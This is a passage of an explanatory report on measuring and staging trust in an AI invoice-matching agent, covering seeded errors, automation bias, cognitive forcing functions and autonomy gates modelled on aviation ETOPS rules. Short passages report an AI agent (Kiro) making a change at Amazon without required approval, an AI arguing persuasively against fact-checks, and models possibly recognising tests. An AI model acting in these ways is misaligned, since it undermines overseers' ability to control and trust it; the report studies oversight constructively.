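6. An expert re-examines a sample of the genuine invoices that the clerks rejected, to see how many the agent had matched correctly.

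#### What 36 out of 50 means

Suppose the clerks review 2,000 of the agent's matches, and the employer has mixed in another 50 with seeded errors. They catch 36 of the 50, or 72%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 83%.

The clerks also report 72 real mistakes. If they catch real mistakes as often as seeded ones, the agent made about 100 (72 ÷ 0.72), and 28 got through. An employer that counted only the reported mistakes would put the agent's error rate at 3.6% instead of 5%. The estimate is rough, though. Across the confidence interval, the number that got through ranges from about 15 to 51.

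This uncertainty can affect whether the review is worth paying for. If a mistake costs £60, a check that catches 72% of mistakes saves an average of 0.05 × 0.72 × £60 = £2.16, slightly more than its £2 cost. But the check would save only £1.74 if the true catch rate were 58%, and £2.49 if it were 83%. If the clerks kept catching 72%, the employer would need about 300 seeded errors to be confident that the review saves more than it costs. If a mistake cost £200, the check would save at least £5.80, so 50 seeded errors would be enough.

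#### Scoring individuals

Judging each person takes many more seeded errors than judging a team. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners over four years. With about 100 images per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person.

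The Spearman–Brown formula shows how many images this would take. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, it needs about 171 images to reach 0.8 and 386 to reach 0.9. A clerk who saw one seeded error each working day would need about eight months to get a score reliable enough to justify sending her for more training. Employers should therefore usually judge teams rather than individuals.

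The airport data also provide some evidence that seeded errors measure how well people catch real ones. Screeners who caught more projected images did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This relationship held at only one airport and may not hold for invoices, so an employer should compare its clerks' scores with what the expert finds in the approved work.

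Seeded errors can also show when reviewers need a break. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, reports a study in which screeners with a high workload caught 2% fewer projected images after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed tasks about every 20 minutes, whereas a clerk may spend a whole afternoon approving invoices.

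### Problems with seeded errors

Reviewers may catch seeded errors because the errors look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the projected weapon lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this problem, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of the images instead of 11.7%.

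That effect is small, but the gap could be larger in an office. Someone who makes up mistakes for an invoice agent might swap two digits in an amount, while the agent's real mistake might be paying a supplier with almost the same name as the right one. Copying the agent's past mistakes makes the seeded errors more realistic, but an update may change the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 and the employer adds errors to 2.5% of the work, the clerks will see 25 seeded errors for each real one. This should help keep them alert, but the employer can't assume they will catch as many mistakes after the seeding stops.

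Staff may resent the tests, especially if their pay depends on the results. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. This can be unfair when there are few seeded errors. If an employer gives extra training to anyone who catches fewer than 14 out of 20, a clerk who normally catches 80% of mistakes has a 9% chance of being sent to training through bad luck. Staff would probably object less if the employer told them about the seeding in advance, used team results, and treated a missed error as something to learn from.

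The most serious risk is that a seeded error has real consequences. A projected gun exists only on a screen, but a seeded invoice could send money to the wrong supplier if the software fails to block it. An employer should therefore use seeded errors only where a later step can reliably stop them, and check daily that it has accounted for them all. Agents that act immediately need more care. A seeded request to delete files should point to a copy, and a hospital should test staff with simulated patients rather than put a false dose in a real patient's record.

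### Practice with failures

Once an employer can measure both error rates, it can test ways to reduce them. One of the more promising ways is to let people experience the machine's failures during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

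In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. At the next unreported fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only received a warning seem to have learned from the aid's first failure, but in an office such a failure could be expensive.

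The practice didn't help with every kind of mistake. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the groups differed little. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Clerks using the invoice agent would need to practise with both wrong matches and suspicious invoices that the agent failed to flag.

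Of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 20% had opened all the information they needed to disprove it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish between people who don't check fully, people who see contradictory evidence but discount it, and people who look at the evidence without taking it in. More practice at opening purchase orders would help only the first group. This may be part of why Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

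The students who had seen failures during practice also looked up information about a third more often while the aid was reporting no problems. The extra checking was useful in this test, but could waste time with a very reliable agent.

Research on language models suggests that people need to see the right answers when they practise. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues learned from a model's record only when they saw the answers, and the short training on GPT-4's limitations didn't protect BCG's consultants. A training session for clerks could include 20 invoices that the agent has already matched, some of them wrongly, and show the correct match after each decision the clerks make.

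### Accountability for accuracy

Holding people accountable for their accuracy might also make them check more. In an experiment Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid. Accountability made no such difference to the pilots Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because they already felt as responsible as they could.

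Accountability can also lead people to reject good advice, as freelancers in Almog's study did when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. An employer that wants accurate work should therefore judge people's decisions by their accuracy, not by how often they match the agent's. Seeded errors help because the employer already knows the correct answers in those cases.

### Making people think before they accept

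Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing functions. A common one requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in research on single-decision tasks, these methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have.

Much of the evidence on cognitive forcing functions comes from Buçinca and colleagues (2021). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forcing functions in that study significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. An employer that chose a method by asking staff which one they liked could easily pick the least effective.

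The methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. In that study, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These may be the people employers most need to reach.

#### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on tasks closer to an AI agent's work. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

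The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises gave no extra benefit and may have been worse. But people thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a method by its popularity.

For the invoice agent, a question about assumptions might be "Is the agent assuming that the whole order arrived?" This takes a few seconds and directs the clerk to part deliveries, which the agent often gets wrong. But if the same question appears on every invoice, clerks could soon start clicking through it without thinking. Ghosh and colleagues designed their study around overreliance, so an employer that copies the method should also measure whether it makes staff reject more good work.

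#### When caution also costs good advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both error rates in an experiment with 400 people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Everyone answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, then saw the model's advice and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half the advice to be wrong and paid small bonuses for right answers. Some people saw the ordinary advice, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's least certain words highlighted, or as an argument without the final answer.

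The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Type of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Everyone in this experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, but even people given ordinary advice still followed it more than half the time when it was wrong. Only 36% of first answers were right, and deciding first may do little for people who have no confidence in their own answer.

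Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the final answer made people follow less wrong advice, but they seem to have become warier of all advice. They also rejected more good advice, though these increases could be due to chance. The evidence for a trade-off is stronger in a second task, where people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Leaving out the final figure cut the share of bad advice that people followed from 85% to 57%, but raised the share of good advice that they rejected from 9% to 33%. These figures count any move towards the model's estimate as following it. None of the changes significantly improved people's overall performance in either task.

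Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much each mistake costs. Suppose highlighting had the same effect on clerks reviewing 1,000 invoices, of which the agent gets 50 wrong. They would catch 9 more mistakes (18% of 50) but also reject 133 more correct matches (14% of 950). If each mistake costs £60, catching the extra mistakes saves £540, but redoing 133 matches by hand at £5 each costs £665. If each mistake costs £200, the saving rises to £1,800, which is more than the cost of redoing the matches.

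The reminder to verify was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and only on the logic questions. This is surprising, since a standard warning made no significant difference to the medical students in the trial that Blanchard and colleagues cite. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment each answered only two logic questions, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day. The reminder costs almost nothing, so an employer could reasonably try it, but should measure its effect again after a few months.

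Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after people made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one. So when a clerk says she is confident in an approval, that is weak evidence that she checked it well.

### Explaining the AI and disclosing its limits

Telling people more about how an AI reached its answer doesn't reliably stop them from accepting wrong answers. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, showing some people how the adviser had calculated its recommendation removed their extra tendency to reject good advice from the less reliable adviser. It didn't make them less likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable one. Showing the calculation would therefore suit an employer whose staff reject too much good advice, but not one whose staff have stopped checking.

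Explanations may help more when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An invoice agent could show the relevant line of the purchase order next to the line on the invoice, so that a clerk can compare them quickly. A paragraph justifying the match might make it more convincing without making it easier to check.

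Telling people about an AI's limitations has also had mixed results. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. The AI was an image classifier rather than a language model. The researchers measured people's trust in its predictions, not whether they acted on them. One group learned that blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one group saw no examples.

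Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the limitations changed how people rated individual predictions, but inconsistently. Scores on a general trust questionnaire didn't differ once the researchers allowed for people's backgrounds. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples also made no difference. Their trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but nobody told them the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

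Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But the AI's performance differed between the sets, so the match would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust ratings. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in those ratings, so people may not have noticed much difference in the AI's performance.

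Like warnings, reliability information seems more useful when it shows people where to expect failures. In Talone (2019), *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, people worked with a simulated robot that was right 90% of the time in some surroundings and 10% in others. Those who knew what affected the robot's reliability relied on it more when it was working well and less when it was working badly. Raising the stakes made no difference. By contrast, knowing the overall false-alarm rate did not help participants in Knocton and colleagues' study find mines, perhaps because it didn't show them which images to check more closely.

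### What employers are starting to measure

Some advisers on AI adoption have begun to recommend measuring more than how much workers use it. In 2026, Deloitte proposed that employers look for signs of judgement, such as whether workers question an AI's recommendations, verify its sources and revise its output. It says only half of executives regularly verify the quality of AI output when making decisions. If someone repeatedly accepts answers without adding anything, Deloitte suggests the system could prompt them to pause or arrange a conversation with a colleague.

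Deloitte's trust surveys give AI tools higher scores when workers consider them consistent and dependable. The measures it now proposes are closer to what an employer needs to know, because they would show that a clerk had stopped opening purchase orders even if she reported no change in her trust. Deloitte also says that employers should use this data to help workers develop, not to monitor them. Staff who fear surveillance might open files just to create a record of having done so.

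Counting checks doesn't show whether they work. A clerk could question every match and reject many good ones, or open every purchase order and miss half the mistakes. In a company that rewards verification, people might ask the agent "Are you sure?" after every answer, much as some Amazon employees gave AI trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. This could make matters worse. Deloitte cites a study in which AI responded to fact-checks with many persuasive arguments for its original answer.

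An employer could compare these records with how many seeded errors the clerks catch. If clerks rarely open purchase orders and miss most seeded errors, the employer should find out whether they lack time or think the checks are pointless. If they open every order and still miss the errors, they may need training or a clearer screen. If they catch nearly all the seeded errors but also reject many correct matches, they may need evidence of what the agent does well.

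## Tying permissions and messages to measured performance

An employer can measure an agent and its reviewers carefully and still ignore the results when the launch date arrives. It can guard against this by setting gates in advance. A gate is a rule that allows a trust milestone only after stated measurements are good enough. A trust milestone is a point in a rollout when the employer tells staff to rely on the agent more or gives the agent more freedom.

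Performance requirements need to apply to what staff are told about an AI agent as well as to what it is permitted to do. If an enthusiastic launch persuades clerks to approve purchase orders without opening them, the agent will be working almost unsupervised even though it officially needs their approval. Permissions can also expand before employees trust the AI, as when Kiro made a change at Amazon without a second person's approval while some employees still doubted the company's AI tools.

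### Four stages for the invoice agent

A cautious employer might introduce the invoice agent like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff hear | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Record the payments it would make | Nobody knows yet how reliable it is | Reviewed drafts should contain fewer mistakes than matching by hand | It stays here until it passes |
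| Drafts, all reviewed | Prepare payments that only a clerk can release | Its error rate on each type of invoice, and an instruction to check every one | Upper bound on serious errors of 1% or less, and reviewers who catch at least 90% of seeded errors | A new version fails its tests, or drafts no longer beat matching by hand |
| Sampled review | Release routine payments under £1,000, except a random fifth that go to a clerk first | Which invoices they can leave unopened and which they can't | A stricter limit on serious errors, and a successful test of undoing the agent's actions | Two serious errors in the last 100 reviews, or one very expensive error |
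| Independent action | Complete reversible tasks alone | What it does alone, how to undo it and whom to tell | Regular audits continue | An action that nobody could undo, or a bad audit |

The first gate can be fairly loose. If clerks get 3% of invoices wrong by hand, and reviewers catch 80% of the agent's mistakes, the agent could get almost 15% wrong and its reviewed drafts would still have fewer errors than the clerks' work. Later gates need to be stricter because fewer people see each invoice before the company pays it.

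The agent should have to qualify for lighter review separately for each type of invoice. It gets 99% of routine invoices right but only 59% of credit notes and part deliveries, so clerks might check only a sample of routine invoices but keep checking every credit note. The criteria in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write, defend and test software, similarly set a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action.

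Some tasks should never reach the last stage. The agent can schedule a payment for Friday by itself if a clerk can cancel it on Thursday, but nobody can unsend an email containing a supplier's bank details. Even a reversible action may take a long time to undo. Amazon's customers waited 13 hours for the service that Kiro had interrupted, so an employer should practise undoing an agent's actions before relying on that as a safeguard.

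#### Published levels of autonomy

Researchers have published several scales of how much freedom an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything the agent does, while an observer can only monitor it and switch it off in an emergency. An approver steps in when the agent fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. The paper lists "meaningless approvals" as a problem designers still have to solve at the approver level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, uses the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

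The labels for agent levels can confuse people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out one scale where level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning a person calls on the AI for help, and another where level 3 is "User as a consultant", meaning the agent leads and asks the person for advice. A company policy that permits "level 3 agents" could therefore mean very different things to different readers. A list of what the agent may do would be clearer, but the employer would still have to decide what evidence each level requires.

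### The gate to sampled review

Suppose a serious error means paying the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, and costs £200 on average to put right. The agent's other mistakes, such as choosing the wrong budget code, are cheap to correct at the end of the month.

To put the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate at 1% or less, the employer needs about 300 invoices with no serious errors, 475 with one, or 630 with two. A larger test is less likely to fail a good agent. An agent with a true rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of getting through 300 invoices without a serious error, but an 87% chance of making no more than two in 630. The employer should choose the number of invoices before the test starts, because adding more until the agent passes gives a bad agent more chances to pass by luck.

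The second requirement, that reviewers catch at least 90% of seeded errors, partly protects the first. If only reviewers look for serious errors and they miss one in ten, the employer needs about 330 clean invoices rather than 300.

Reviewers who catch 90 of 100 seeded errors meet the requirement as written, but their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 82% to 95%. They would need to catch 96 for the employer to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%. The employer should also limit how many correct matches reviewers reject.

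#### How many errors escape

Let *e* be the agent's rate of serious errors, *s* the share of invoices that clerks review, and *c* the share of errors they catch when they do. A clerk stops an error only by both reviewing the invoice and noticing what is wrong, which happens with probability *s* × *c*. The share of all invoices whose errors escape is therefore

*e* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

If the agent's error rate is right at the 1% limit and reviewers catch 90% of errors, full review leaves errors in 1% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1% of invoices. Reviewing a fifth of invoices leaves errors in 1% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82%, about eight times as many. The table applies these rates to 10,000 invoices, assuming each check costs £2.

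| Share reviewed | Serious errors that escape | Cost of reviews | Cost of escaped errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | £20,000 | £2,000 | £22,000 |
| Half | 55 | £10,000 | £11,000 | £21,000 |
| A fifth | 82 | £4,000 | £16,400 | £20,400 |
| None | 100 | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Moving to sampled review saves £16,000 of clerks' time but lets through 72 more errors, which cost £14,400. The net saving is only £1,600, and it disappears if a serious error costs more than £222. If each one cost £2,000, sampling would lose the company £128,000, and the limit would have to be about 0.1% rather than 1%. The 1% limit therefore suits these invoices but not every task.

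These figures assume the worst agent the gate is meant to allow. If the agent's true error rate were 0.2%, about 16 errors would get through under sampled review instead of two, and the company would save about £13,100.

#### Why review a fifth at all

Reviewing nothing is the cheapest option in the table. Reviewing a sample costs an extra £400, but it can show the employer that the agent has got worse. Suppose the agent handles 100 routine invoices a week for the department, and an update raises its rate of serious errors to 5%. Clerks who review 20 invoices a week would find their second serious error after a little over two weeks, on average, and the agent would go back to full review. About nine other serious errors would have been missed by then. If nobody reviewed anything, the employer would have to wait for suppliers to complain.

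The rule should rarely send a good agent back. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is still 0.2%, clerks have about a 1.4% chance of finding two or more in 100 reviews.

Reviewers' vigilance also matters at this stage because it affects how quickly they notice that the agent has got worse. If their catch rate dropped from 90% to 50%, the share of invoices with escaped errors would rise only from 0.82% to 0.9%, but they would take four weeks rather than two to discover the decline. Staying alert would also be harder, because with a good agent they would see a real serious error only about once every six months. The employer should therefore keep seeding errors after the agent has passed the gate.

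### The precedent of twin-engine aircraft

Aviation regulators have long used gates of this kind to decide how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport. If one engine fails, the aircraft must reach an airport on the other. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the limits grew. From 1953, twin-engine aircraft had to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport. As engines became more reliable, the FAA began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, under a system called ETOPS.

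Each step required experience at the one before. The world's fleet of a given aircraft and engine normally had to complete 250,000 engine-hours. An airline then had to fly that combination for 12 months to qualify for a 120-minute limit, and for another 12 months under that limit to qualify for 180 minutes. Today, the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* requires at least 24 months of flying with a limit of 180 minutes or more, including 12 months at 240, before an airline can go beyond 240 minutes.

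The engines also have to meet a limit on how often they shut down in flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the maximum rates for approving a design, and the FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* sets the rates above which an airline must review its operations. The table leaves out an exception for the North Pacific.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours allowed for approval, worldwide | Rate above which an airline must review its operations |
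|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The limits get stricter because a longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail. The chance of that is roughly the hourly shutdown rate multiplied by the length of the diversion. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the risk on a two-hour diversion is one in 10,000. The risk falls to about one in 17,000 on a three-hour diversion at a rate of 0.02, and to one in 25,000 on a four-hour diversion at 0.01, so each diversion is safer even though pilots can fly further from an airport.

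This calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, which might not be true if a mechanic made the same mistake on both. Airlines therefore generally can't do the same critical maintenance on both engines during one visit. If they can't avoid it, they have to use different technicians or have a second qualified person supervise. An employer that uses one AI agent to check another should be similarly careful about using the same model for both.

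#### How airlines lose approval

An airline whose engine shutdown rate is too high must send the FAA a report on the causes within 30 days, but it doesn't automatically lose its approval. If the engine's design caused the shutdowns, the FAA may ask the manufacturer to fix it without penalising the airline. If the airline's maintenance or operations caused them, the FAA may reduce how far the airline's aircraft can fly from an airport.

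Investigating the cause is particularly important for small airlines. Two twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 16,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.06 per 1,000 hours, above every limit in the table. A small accounts department has the same difficulty, because one wrong payment might be the first sign that the agent has got worse or might just be bad luck.

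Approval based on less experience can be easier to lose. *CAAP 21*, guidance from the United Arab Emirates' regulator, the GCAA, warns that if an aircraft receives 180-minute approval as soon as it enters service, one serious event could lead to immediate revocation.

An employer also needs to decide what would allow an agent to move forward again after being sent back. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses how AI companies respond when a model proves risky. It reports finding no numerical thresholds for resuming work, only phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". It also describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to make the standard for resuming stricter than the one for pausing. The same principle could apply to the invoice agent. Two serious errors in 100 reviews would send it back, and to return it would have to pass the whole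 gate again, with no more than two serious errors in 630 reviews.

#### Where the comparison is weak

Tying permissions to measured performance is easier in aviation than in an office. Pilots notice when an engine stops, but a wrong payment can stay hidden for months. Airlines also pool their experience of the same engine, which is harder for companies to do with invoices because their invoices differ.

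Even ETOPS leaves some uncertainty. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours meet the limit of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but would also be consistent with a true rate of about 0.04. The FAA also requires manufacturers to list the circumstances and cause of each shutdown and to carry out a test flight with an engine off.

The FAA says twin-engine aircraft became more reliable largely because of its ETOPS requirements. The agency is judging its own rules, and engines might have improved anyway. But the claim is plausible, because a manufacturer could sell more aircraft by making its engines reliable enough for longer routes. If employers gave agents more freedom only after good results, AI suppliers would have a similar reason to reduce serious errors.

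AI companies have begun to expand access to their own models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. An employer that buys the finished model still needs its own reviews, because OpenAI's can't show how well the model matches that employer's invoices.

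### When waiting costs too much

Gates delay the benefits of a good agent. At 100 invoices a week, a test on 630 takes more than six weeks. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is 0.2%, skipping a check saves £2 and costs an average of 36p in escaped errors. Clerks could have skipped checks on 504 invoices during the test, so the delay costs the company about £830.

If the rate is really 5%, each skipped check loses the company £7. Moving to sampled review without the test would cost about £3,500 over the same period if nobody noticed the problem. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the employer puts the chance that the agent is this bad above about one in five. An employer with good evidence from elsewhere could reasonably choose a shorter test.

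The FAA faced a similar objection. It normally required a year of operation under 120-minute approval before granting 180-minute approval, but in 1994 it set conditions under which the Boeing 777 could receive 180-minute approval along with its basic certification (Federal Register, 2003). Current rules still allow manufacturers to replace service experience with extra testing. They must show that they have fixed relevant problems from their earlier aircraft, and fly diversions of the maximum length, including some on one engine. An intermediate option requires 15,000 engine-hours of service rather than 250,000. Airlines can also qualify without the usual experience, and most approvals between the introduction of that option and 2008 used it.

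An employer can save time in the same way by running several thousand old invoices through the agent, including plenty of awkward ones, which might take a day. But like shadow running, this can't test how suppliers reply or whether clerks stay vigilant, so the employer should still move through the later stages one at a time.

#### When the agent changes

Another objection is that suppliers update AI models faster than employers can collect evidence about them. Airlines also change their procedures, and the FAA must finish reviewing any substantial change to ETOPS maintenance or training before an airline can put it into effect. Whether a change is substantial depends partly on the airline's experience.

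For the invoice agent, a new model would count as a substantial change. Clerks could then review every invoice while the new version processes a stored set of invoices that neither it nor its supplier has seen. If it passes, clerks could review half of its live work for a few weeks, then return to reviewing a fifth. If the supplier needs to fix a security flaw urgently, the employer should install the update at once, since waiting could be more dangerous, and go back to full review.

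Some suppliers may change the model without telling anyone. An agent from such a supplier should stay at the drafts stage, because the evidence for giving it more freedom could go out of date at any time.

### What staff should hear

Staff should hear how the agent has performed on particular work, and what this means for how they should check it. Suppose the agent has just passed the gate to sampled review. A manager might announce:

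"In March, the agent made one serious error in 630 routine invoices. You no longer need to open routine invoices under £1,000 unless the system sends you one. The agent got 41 of 100 credit notes and part deliveries wrong, so you still need to check all of those."

A specific warning like this is more useful than "our agent is 95% accurate", although both could be true. The date also helps clerks recognise when the result is old. Champions and trainers should use the same figures, because otherwise an enthusiastic colleague could persuade people to skip checks that the current stage requires.

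During shadow running, an honest manager will tell staff that nobody knows yet how reliable the agent is. This needn't put them off, and the manager can also explain what the company hopes the agent will do, how the test works and when the results will arrive. Staff who worry about their jobs or their data also need answers.

Usage targets should also match the stage. At the drafts stage, the employer could set a target for the number of drafts clerks review, but not for the number they accept. A bonus for leaving invoices unopened makes no sense at any stage, because the system selects which ones need a review.

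Employers should tell clerks when the agent has more freedom than usual or has lost some, and why. They should announce a loss as clearly as a gain. ETOPS similarly requires an airline to tell the crew each time it plans a flight that could be more than 180 minutes from an airport, and to explain why it chose the route. If the agent goes back to full review because it confused two suppliers with similar names, clerks who know the reason can look for that mistake in payments it has already made.

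Even an accurate message might make reviewers complacent, because they have good reason to expect few mistakes once they hear that the agent has passed a difficult test. The employer can check for this by planting errors and comparing how many the reviewers catch before and after the announcement.

### Who should do the measuring

The team that runs an adoption programme shouldn't also decide whether the agent has passed, because even honest members may excuse its errors. Suppose the agent pays the wrong amount on four invoices out of 630, when the gate allows two. Someone whose bonus depends on adoption could easily decide that two of the errors were the suppliers' fault because the invoices were badly printed, and the agent would then pass.

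A company's internal auditors, or finance staff whose pay doesn't depend on adoption, could measure the agent's performance. They should decide what counts as a serious error and choose the invoices before the test starts. A small company could ask its outside accountant to recheck a random sample. The adoption team can still suggest tasks, train staff and pass on complaints about the agent.

Auditors may have the opposite bias. People will blame them for a disaster that follows their approval, but probably won't notice the savings they delay, so they might demand far more evidence than a task needs. A manager who answers for both the savings and the losses should therefore set the limits before seeing any results, and the auditors should report whether the agent has met them.

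*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also distinguishes operators, who approve individual actions, from supervisors, who decide which actions need approval. The paper argues that an operator who can't meet the conditions for effective oversight shouldn't count as oversight. By that standard, a clerk who catches only 20% of seeded errors is a weak safeguard, even if she signs off on every payment.

People who measure performance need access as well as independence. Airlines collect their own data on shutdowns, but they must report each one to the FAA within 96 hours, and the FAA controls their approval. OpenAI has started to bring in outsiders to assess its models and safeguards. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety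 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the pilot appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An internal auditor likewise needs the invoices, the agent's logs and the list of seeded errors, not just the adoption team's slides.

#### When people game the measures

Even with independent measurement, some people can still game the test an agent must pass to gain permissions. Clerks might warn one another when a seeded error appears. A supplier might tune its agent to the stored invoices if it gets hold of them. A manager might move difficult invoices out of the routine category just before a test. Moving them is harmless if clerks then check those invoices, but not if the invoices go back to the routine category once the agent has passed.

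Measuring both overreliance and underreliance makes cheating harder. Auditors can also recheck a small random sample of payments that nobody reviewed. If they find many more errors than the official figures predict, the measurement is faulty.

The agent may behave differently during a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses whether results from fixed tests carry over to real use, and whether models can recognise when they are being tested. It describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during use and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. An employer can reduce the problem by placing test invoices with realistic dates and suppliers in the agent's ordinary queue.

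### Tasks without a clear right answer

The gates for the invoice agent work only if someone can tell whether a payment is right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many decisions can't be judged right or wrong in this way, and that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to them anyway.

Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The AI is right about the distance and the hiker follows its advice, but the path has no trees for shelter. The hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker trusted a correct answer, but this doesn't settle whether taking the left path was a good decision. It might have been better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

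The argument rests on a distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the options and the possible outcomes, and they know the probabilities or could find them out. In a large-world problem, some of the options, outcomes or goals are unclear or unknowable. Benk and Sokol say that calibrating trust makes sense only in small worlds, because it depends on three conditions:

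1. Someone must know the correct answer. A map can show which path is shorter, but nobody can look up which one will avoid an injury.

2. The standard for judging the AI must stay the same. People often work out what they want while they are deciding, and the AI's advice may change their goals.

3. The question must be settled. Asking only whether to trust the AI about the shorter path leaves out whether the hiker should be choosing by distance, or walking at all.

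Benk and Sokol add that experiments often avoid these difficulties by turning a large-world problem into a small-world one with an answer that researchers can score. This makes reliance easier to measure, but it may remove what made the original decision hard.

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision. The lowest is the choice itself, such as which path to take. Above it is the choice of a strategy for deciding, and above that is the structure of the problem, including its goals and alternatives. Delegating to an AI is one strategy. Others, listed by Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, include following a rule, keeping to a routine and taking a small, reversible step. Calibrated trust helps people judge whether to delegate, but not whether they have considered the right goals and alternatives. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people with the higher levels too, by showing what is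 uncertain and working through it with them.

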